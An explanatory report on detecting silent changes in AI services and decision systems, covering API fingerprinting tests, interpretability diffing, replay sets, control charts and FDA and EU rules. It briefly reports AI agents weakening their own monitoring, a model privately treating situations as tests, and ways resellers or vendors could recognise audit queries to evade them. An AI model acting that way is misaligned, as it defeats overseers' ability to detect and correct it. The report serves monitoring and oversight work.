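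The researchers then monitored 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights. They flagged a change only if the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint and also large in absolute terms. The threshold had to be high because there were about 375,000 hourly tests, which at the 5% level would have given nearly 19,000 false alarms if nothing had changed.

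It is unclear how many of the 37 mattered to users. The team asked four providers about some earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and the other two would not share details, although one said it makes changes regularly. In one case, the token labels changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the service splits text into tokens.

The method also requires the provider to return these probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, did so.

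*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement with a method called B3IT, which uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply. The auditor sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses among tokens, to zero. The model should then always give its most likely token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny variations in the arithmetic decide which one it gives. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and it then gives the same token every time.

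To find such prompts, the auditor sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The auditor then records 50 answers to each of five of these prompts as a reference, and later checks the service by collecting three more answers to each. If the two tokens are equally likely, all three answers to a prompt will match by chance a quarter of the time. This will happen for all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks, so it is strong evidence of a change.

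In tests on altered models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost about $2.20 a year. The closest text-only alternative, a zero-temperature version of the test from Gao and colleagues, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. B3IT also found eight lasting changes among 53 live endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the provider began sending requests for one Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters.

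The researchers found near ties on about three quarters of the endpoints they searched. The prompts that produce them are specific to one model, so after a change the auditor must search for new ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this search by using the same set of ordinary prompts for every endpoint, before and after each change.

A lender can also replay a set of applicants close to the cut-off. Their decisions are the most likely to flip, so this set gives early warning of a small change in the rule. It exaggerates the share of all applicants affected, so the lender still needs a random set to estimate that share.

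Replacing a whole model is easier to detect than adjusting one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to find out whether a reseller could pass one off as another. The auditor gives the model five questions, 50 times each, and the model answers by picking from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the auditor compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers to each question from the genuine model. For the four models in the cost analysis, the audit was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents.

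The audit combines the five results in a way that can still detect a change when only one question reveals it. If one question gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005.

### Looking inside the model

An owner can also check which information a model uses, even if its decisions have not changed. Feature attribution divides a model's score for a case among its inputs. When a credit score is a sum of points, an input's contribution is the number of points it adds compared with an average applicant. For more complicated models, a common method, Shapley values, adds the inputs one at a time, in many orders, and averages how much each one changes the score.

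Suppose the old screener ignores employment status, and the new one adds five points for salaried applicants and subtracts five for the self-employed. In a replay set with equal numbers of both, the average contribution of employment status is still zero because the gains and losses cancel. But the average size of the contribution, ignoring its sign, rises from zero to five points. The lender should chart this average size and calculate it on the replay set, so that a new mix of applicants does not affect it.

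Attribution can reveal a change that replaying decisions would miss. Suppose a lender switched between the two credit-scoring models that make identical predictions. If it replayed cases drawn from the same data, no decision would change, but a chart of gender's contribution would show the difference.

These charts also produce alarms that do not matter. If income and tax payments carry nearly the same information, a retrained model may rely more on one and less on the other with little effect on any applicant. Different attribution methods can also assign different importance to such inputs, so the lender has to use the same method throughout.

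Researchers can learn little about a changed rule in a language model from a list of influential input words, so they compare the internal activity of the two models instead. If developers made the new model by training the old one a little further, researchers can subtract one model's activity from the other's. This does not work for models trained separately, because they organize information differently and their internal numbers do not correspond one to one.

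A crosscoder is a separate network that helps compare the old and new models. It learns to reconstruct both models' activity on the same text from a shared list of patterns. If a pattern is strong in the new model and almost absent in the old one, it may be part of what changed. Anthropic's interpretability team published an early note on the method, "Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing", on its Transformer Circuits Thread site in February 2025. The model may not use a new pattern in its decisions, but researchers can test whether it does by suppressing the pattern and counting how many decisions change.

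*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that translates a model's internal activity directly into text. One copy of the model learns to describe the activity in words, and another learns to rebuild the activity from the description. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model treated its situation as a test without saying so. An auditor could run the same prompts through two versions of a model and compare the descriptions, which might expose a difference that neither version states.

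Training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so a plausible description may still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods, such as varying the prompt.

In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to understand models fully toward safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a model's activity into text already support Anthropic's production monitors, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

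Lindsey also says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an auditor who compares only written reasoning may see less of what has changed. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

### Cases that no test contains

A replay set tests only the kinds of case it contains. If people whose last employer has gone bankrupt make up one applicant in 10,000, a random set of 300 applications has only a 3% chance of including any of them, so it would probably miss the rule that refuses them. Only a lender that already suspects a problem with this group would know to collect 300 of their applications, or to take real applications and change only the employer. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains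 a model can plant a hidden change that no feasible number of queries would reveal.

A replay set becomes less representative as the applicants change. Each month, the lender can run both the old and new versions of the system on a batch of recent cases, then use that batch to replace a tenth of the set. If it replaces the whole set on the day of a release, it loses the comparison between the two versions.

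A reseller or vendor can also learn to recognise the test cases. A message containing only the letter "x", or a request to pick a colour, looks unlike ordinary use. Miao and colleagues point out that a dishonest reseller could spot such questions and send only those to the genuine model. A vendor that has seen the lender's replay set could adjust each new version until it reproduced all 300 decisions. Secret cases drawn from recent real use are harder to recognise, and measurements taken during ordinary use avoid the problem.

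### Alarms from harmless changes

A very sensitive test produces many alarms that don't matter. When Miao and colleagues changed a model's configuration but kept the same model, their test sometimes rejected it, even after minor changes. The answers had changed, so the rejection was correct, but it was not evidence that anyone had swapped the model.

Tests can also disagree because they measure different things. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which software tools a model chooses when it works as an agent. It found no difference from the reference on seven of nine live endpoints. Gao and colleagues' test, which compares wording, found no difference on only one, and a third test found none on only two. Hidden instructions a provider adds to each request may explain some of these disagreements, because they can change a model's wording without changing which tools it picks. A company might reasonably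 ignore such a change if its agents only place orders, but perhaps not if it publishes the model's text.

The decisions matter most to the lender. It can use a sensitive test that is easy to run to detect a change, then run the same set of applications through both versions of the system to see how many applicants get a different decision and who they are.

### Access, findings and gaps

| Test | Access needed | Changes it can find | Changes it can miss |
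|---|---|---|---|
| Charts by subgroup | Decisions and each applicant's group | Shifts between the chosen groups | Shifts that cancel within every chosen group |
| Replay set, counting all flips | Saved cases, old decisions and a way to run the system | Any flip among the saved cases, if the system is repeatable | Rare flips and kinds of case not in the set |
| McNemar's test on a replay set | The same | A net change in approvals or accuracy | Flips that balance |
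| Disagreement within and between versions | The same, plus repeated runs of both versions | Changes in how often a varying system gives each answer | Small changes, unless the set is large |
| Comparison of text (Gao and colleagues) | Text answers and a trusted reference | Replacement, compression and further training | Very small changes, and new combinations of equally common words |
| Multiple-choice questions (Miao and colleagues) | Text answers and stored reference answers | Replacement of the whole model | Replacement that spares recognisable questions |
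| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | Very small changes to the model | Changes that affect only later tokens |
| Near-tied prompts (B3IT) | One token of text at zero temperature | Very small changes to the model | Changes that affect only later tokens, and any change where no near ties exist |
| Feature attribution | The model and its inputs | Greater or lesser reliance on an input, even without flips | Reliance that appears only in cases outside the set |
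| Comparison of internal activity | The internals of both versions | New internal patterns, including some that the model does not put into words | Differences that the tool fails to represent or describes wrongly |

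## What turns monitoring into control, and when is monitoring enough?

Suppose the lender charts approvals of self-employed applicants separately, and the chart signals on the first day of the new loan rule. The signal goes by email to an analyst who cannot switch the screener off and has no instructions about whom to tell. A month later, the analyst mentions it at a meeting. By then the screener has refused at least 3,000 self-employed applicants whom the old version would have approved, as many as it would have refused if the lender had no chart.

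The harm depends on the whole delay:

harmful decisions = harmful decisions per day × (days to detect + days to decide + days to act).

A better chart shortens only the first of the three delays. *Process Monitoring*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calls control charting "more of a monitoring technique than a control technique" because a signal doesn't trigger an automatic correction.

In the chapter's example of limits that prompt different responses, an operator gets a low-priority alarm when the liquid in a storage tank drops to 15% of capacity and a high-priority one at 5%. The lender could also set two limits. At two standard deviations, an analyst would check the data that day, and at three, a duty manager would return all applications to the previous version until someone had explained the shift.

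Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a rough measure when nothing better exists. If a chart covers 90% of decisions, reveals 80% of the faults in them, and leads the lender to correct half of the faults it reveals, the result is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. With the powerless analyst, remediation is close to zero, so the product is too.

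### Four separate abilities

A lender that claims to have its screener under control might mean any of four things:

- It can see the outcomes, such as approvals and defaults.
- It knows which decision rule is running.
- It can predict what that rule will do in cases that have not yet come up.
- It can stop the rule or change it.

Having one of these does not guarantee the others. A programmer who knows which page of code is running can usually work out how it will treat an unusual applicant, but a lender using a large learned model may know exactly which file is running and still be surprised by its decision. A customer of a hosted model can stop using it at any moment but may not know which version they are using. The captain of Flight 006 could always disconnect the autopilot, but did so only after the aircraft had rolled to 64 degrees.

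### Observability and controllability

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, has exact terms for two of these abilities. A system is observable if someone who knows how it works can deduce its internal state from its inputs and outputs over time. It is controllable if its inputs can move it from any state to any other.

Let s be the approval rate for salaried applicants and e the rate for self-employed ones. With equal numbers of each, and leaving chance aside, the total rate is

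y = ½s + ½e.

A total of 60% fits both the old rule, with 60% in each group, and the new rule, with s at 80% and e at 40%, so the state is unobservable from the total alone. If the lender also charts s and sees 80%, it can calculate e as 2 × 60 − 80 = 40%.

Suppose the lender can adjust only the screener's cut-off, and that loosening it by one notch raises both rates by one point. Starting from 80% and 40%, the lender can reach 90% and 50%, or 70% and 30%, but the gap stays at 40 points, so it can see the problem but not correct it. A real cut-off would move the two groups by different amounts, but adjusting it alone would still reach only a narrow set of combinations. If the lender can also reinstall the old version, it has a second input, which restores 60% in both groups.

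Manheim and Homewood stress that controlling a system requires that the system be known and that there be enough feedback. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise, but engineers meet both conditions by working out the relevant situations beforehand and building in limits. Manheim and Homewood argue that nobody can design such limits with current methods when the context changes or when nothing bounds what a system may do.

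### One change to the screener

Suppose the lender wants its screener to fetch each applicant's income from a tax service instead of using the figure the applicant types in. The engineers give the new version an identifier that covers everything that can affect a decision, including the model, the code, the cut-off, any prompt and the data sources. The screener stores this identifier with every decision. The model's name alone would not be enough, because most of the faults in AI services described earlier arose without a new model.

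The engineers also write a change record listing who asked for the change, why, and what the lender expects to happen: fewer inflated incomes, a total approval rate near 60%, and no movement of more than two points in either group. Having these expectations in writing makes a surprise harder to explain away later.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, lists four layers that such a record could cover: the model, the surrounding system (tools, data sources and prompts), the safeguards (filters and thresholds), and the organisation (for example, who oversees the system). A lender could easily forget the organisation. If the loan officer who overrides bad refusals moves to another department, final decisions change even though the software stays the same.

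Before release, the engineers replay 1,000 saved applications with the tax service's figures filled in. Only 15 decisions change, and they are spread evenly across the two groups, so the lender begins a staged release, sending a random tenth of applicants to the new version and the rest to the old one.

In live use, the tax service is slow to return the longer records of self-employed people, and the screener treats a missing income as zero. The software also adjusts its cut-off to pass about 60% of applicants, so salaried applicants take the places that self-employed ones lose. The new version approves 80% of salaried applicants and 40% of self-employed ones. The replay could not reveal this because the saved cases had no missing incomes.

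About 50 self-employed applicants a day go to the new version and 450 to the old one. The standard error of the difference between their approval rates is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 450) ≈ 0.073,

or 7.3 percentage points. The 20-point gap is 2.7 standard errors after one day and 3.9 after two, so the lender will probably have a clear signal by the second evening. By then the new version has refused at least 20 people whom the old one would have approved. With a full release, the figure would have been at least 200. A recession cannot explain the gap, because the lender split the applicants at random and both versions ran on the same days.

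A staged release is less useful for rare or slow faults. If a fault affects one applicant in 10,000, a tenth of the lender's traffic contains such a case only once every 100 days. A two-week trial also cannot measure default rates, because loans take months to go bad.

The duty manager now rolls the change back by sending everyone to the old version. This works only if the lender has kept that version working. If the engineers had already removed the income box from the application form, the old version would not get the income figure it needs.

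Rollback restores the rule but does not undo past decisions. Over two days the new version refused about 60 self-employed applicants. The lender can use the stored identifiers to find and reconsider them, but it cannot so easily take back loans it has paid out.

The manager also needs the authority to act immediately, without permission from colleagues whose targets depend on the release. Manheim and Homewood warn that some organisations include a person in an automated process only to meet a formal requirement, and build the system so that the person's judgement makes no difference. A manager's judgement may also make little difference if there is a stop button but no adequate fallback. If the only alternative to the screener were a loan officer who can handle 100 applications a day, a manager with 1,000 waiting would hesitate to stop the screener.

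### Checking the monitor

A chart that has stopped working can still look stable. If a frozen data feed reported 600 approvals every day, the chart of the total would never signal. *Process Monitoring* recommends an alarm for unusually low variability, which can reveal a dead sensor or a sticking valve. In the loan example, the same number of approvals on three successive days would happen by chance about once in 2,600 tries, so it would be worth investigating.

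The chapter also shows how engineers can check instruments against one another. The flow into a plant unit should equal the flow out. In the chapter's example, two connected units are out of balance by 25% and −34%, but together they are out by only 4%. The overall balance leaves out the readings from the pipes between the units, so one of those sensors is probably faulty. The lender could similarly check that approvals, refusals and pending cases add up to the applications received, and that recorded approvals match the loans it paid out.

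Neither check would reveal that alarms are reaching an abandoned inbox. The lender can test for that by feeding a day of invented data with the 80/40 split into the charting software and timing how long the duty manager takes to respond.

A monitor also needs protection from the system it monitors. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that some of its AI agents had weakened their own monitoring. The loan screener should therefore have no permission to alter the chart's limits, data or logs.

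### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood define control as what people or machines do before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, and oversight as what takes place afterwards or sets policy. By these definitions, a chart that alerts a person is oversight, and it prevents harm only if that person then uses a control.

The same arrangement can fit either definition. An inspector who rejects bad parts from an automated production line may be overseeing the line from outside or acting as a control within a larger system. The loan officer's overrides can also be classified either way. Manheim and Homewood leave the classification to management, but they want the documentation to state which risks the arrangement covers, what it needs to work, how it can fail, and when someone will review it.

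In *Board Oversight of AI*, a post on the Oxford law faculty's blog, Erpenbach warns that a system can keep its approval, its paperwork and its place on the risk register while its role in the company changes. A tool meant to support a decision in effect makes it once people sign off its output as a formality. Staff may also start ranking documents with a program meant to summarise them. Erpenbach proposes a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still shapes the same decision and carries the same risk as when the company approved it. Boards would treat major model updates, changes of provider and new connections to other software as possible reasons to reopen the approval.

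Such a review could reveal changes that a replay set cannot. Suppose the loan officer, who used to reverse 20 refusals a day, gradually stops reading them. The screener's decisions on the saved applications stay the same, yet 20 people a day lose loans they would have received. Manheim and Homewood give a similar example of a self-driving car designed on the assumption that a passenger can take over. That assumption fails when the car carries only children.

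Erpenbach does not explain how a board would notice that a tool's role had changed, whereas Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the first requirement of any oversight. The lender could simply chart its daily overrides, which would show a fall from 20 to none. The functional continuity review counts as oversight under Manheim and Homewood's definitions, so a board that finds a changed role still needs someone who can restrict the tool. Both works rely on argument and examples, and neither tests whether companies that follow its advice have fewer failures.

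### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get some changes approved before making them, by submitting a change control plan for review along with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely impact. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each, but changes outside the plan can still require one, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The plan generally cannot change what the device is for, although *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Medmarc, 2026) describes some narrow exceptions.

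A lender could write a similar plan for its screener. The plan might allow retraining every three months if fewer than 3% of decisions flip on a replay set and neither group's approval rate moves by more than two points. A version that cut self-employed approvals from 60% to 40% would fall outside the plan even if total approvals stayed the same.

The FDA finalised this guidance in December 2024, with a new section on version control (Al-Faruque, 2024, *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*). It issued the current version in August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance creates no legally enforceable duties.

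FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives has been in draft since January 2025. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, the agency made finalising it a top priority for the year from October 2026, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in which it asked how to monitor generative AI devices after release, among other questions.

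### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest requirements on "high-risk" uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after release that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system counts as new and needs a fresh assessment. CERRE explains that a customer who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

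The European Commission's *Recital 128* exempts changes in systems that keep learning, if the provider determined and assessed them beforehand. The FDA takes a similar approach.

CERRE discusses hiring software that raises the same questions as the loan screener. In one case, a company retrains the software on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. In another, staff adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off through the vendor's settings page. Whether either change is substantial depends partly on what the original assessment covered, so a provider that describes future changes broadly may face fewer new assessments. CERRE's project received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. The paper calls for guidance with criteria and worked examples. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines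 in June 2026.

Monitoring each system separately can also miss how a change in one affects another. In CERRE's hospital example, an update makes a model of surgical risk more accurate for elderly patients. A second system uses the risk scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm after surgery. The second system's developers validated it on the old scores, so it may now work less well, even though nobody has changed it and the update was not a substantial modification of the first system.

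The Act also defines post-market monitoring, which requires providers to collect and review experience from a system's use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Keeping a chart without reviewing it would do little to serve that purpose.

The high-risk requirements do not yet apply to a lender. An amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit. For AI used as a safety component in regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

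Advance approval works for changes that somebody intends. The missing incomes in the loan example would not appear in any plan, and nobody would ask whether they amounted to a substantial modification until someone noticed them.

### The case for watching outcomes alone

Some systems need much less control than this. Suppose a company uses a learned program to choose how to compress its backup files. Before deleting an original, separate software restores the compressed copy and compares the two. If they differ, the software compresses the original again with a standard method. The company knows the outcome for every file, and a bad choice wastes only a few seconds. It has no reason to care if an update makes the program treat half of the files differently, as long as the backups are still small and quick to restore.

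Monitoring outcomes is enough here because the stakes are low, the company measures every outcome, and it can easily reverse a mistake. Manheim and Homewood accept a similar argument for some banking fraud, which banks can catch late and still reverse. They also find it plausible that a text-adventure game needs neither oversight nor control, though they warn that developers can too easily call their own products harmless.

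False alarms strengthen the argument. If an investigation costs c, and a share p of alarms reveal a change that would otherwise cause harm worth H, investigating pays only when

p × H > c.

If an investigation costs $500 and one alarm in 50 is useful, H has to exceed $25,000. The stakes are rarely that high for a compressed backup, but they might be for a medical decision.

Another reason for restraint is that adjusting a process in response to its normal variation can make it vary more. The statistician W. Edwards Deming, who championed control charts, called this tampering and warned against it. Suppose that the lender's approval rate varies only by chance, and each morning a manager shifts the cut-off to cancel the previous day's full deviation from 60%. Each day's rate then includes its own random error minus the previous day's. The variance doubles, and the standard deviation rises from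 1.55 to 2.2 percentage points. Points would fall outside the original limits about once a month instead of once a year.

But Deming's warning applies to adjustments, and a lender can investigate a changed rule without adjusting anything. A new software version is also a known outside cause, unlike ordinary variation. The warning applies more to a lender that rolls back its screener whenever a single decision changes, because in some systems a restart alone can change the decision in a few close cases.

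Fairness is a harder problem for the outcomes-only view. The new loan rule keeps total approvals at 60%, and defaults might stay level too, but the screener now refuses 60% of self-employed people instead of 40%. Measuring outcomes for each group would reveal this change, but two rules can have the same approval rate and accuracy in every group the lender charts and still approve different people. The people newly refused have a strong complaint if they were refused for a reason the lender would reject if it knew.

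Good outcomes are also evidence only about the conditions in which they occurred. The rule that refuses anyone whose last employer went bankrupt does almost no damage in a boom, so nobody could detect the problem from outcomes recorded then. The company avoids this problem with its backup program by checking each new kind of file before deleting the original. The lender has no equivalent check, because it never learns whether most of the people it refuses would have repaid.

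Being accountable for a system can require knowing its decision rule, even when the results are good. Erpenbach argues that people remain responsible for decisions they delegate to a system, and that they may end up answering for a system that no longer does what it did when they reviewed it. If a refused applicant asks for an explanation, the lender has to know which version of the system decided the case, what information that version used, and whether someone with the power to change the decision has looked at it, none of which it can learn from its default rate.
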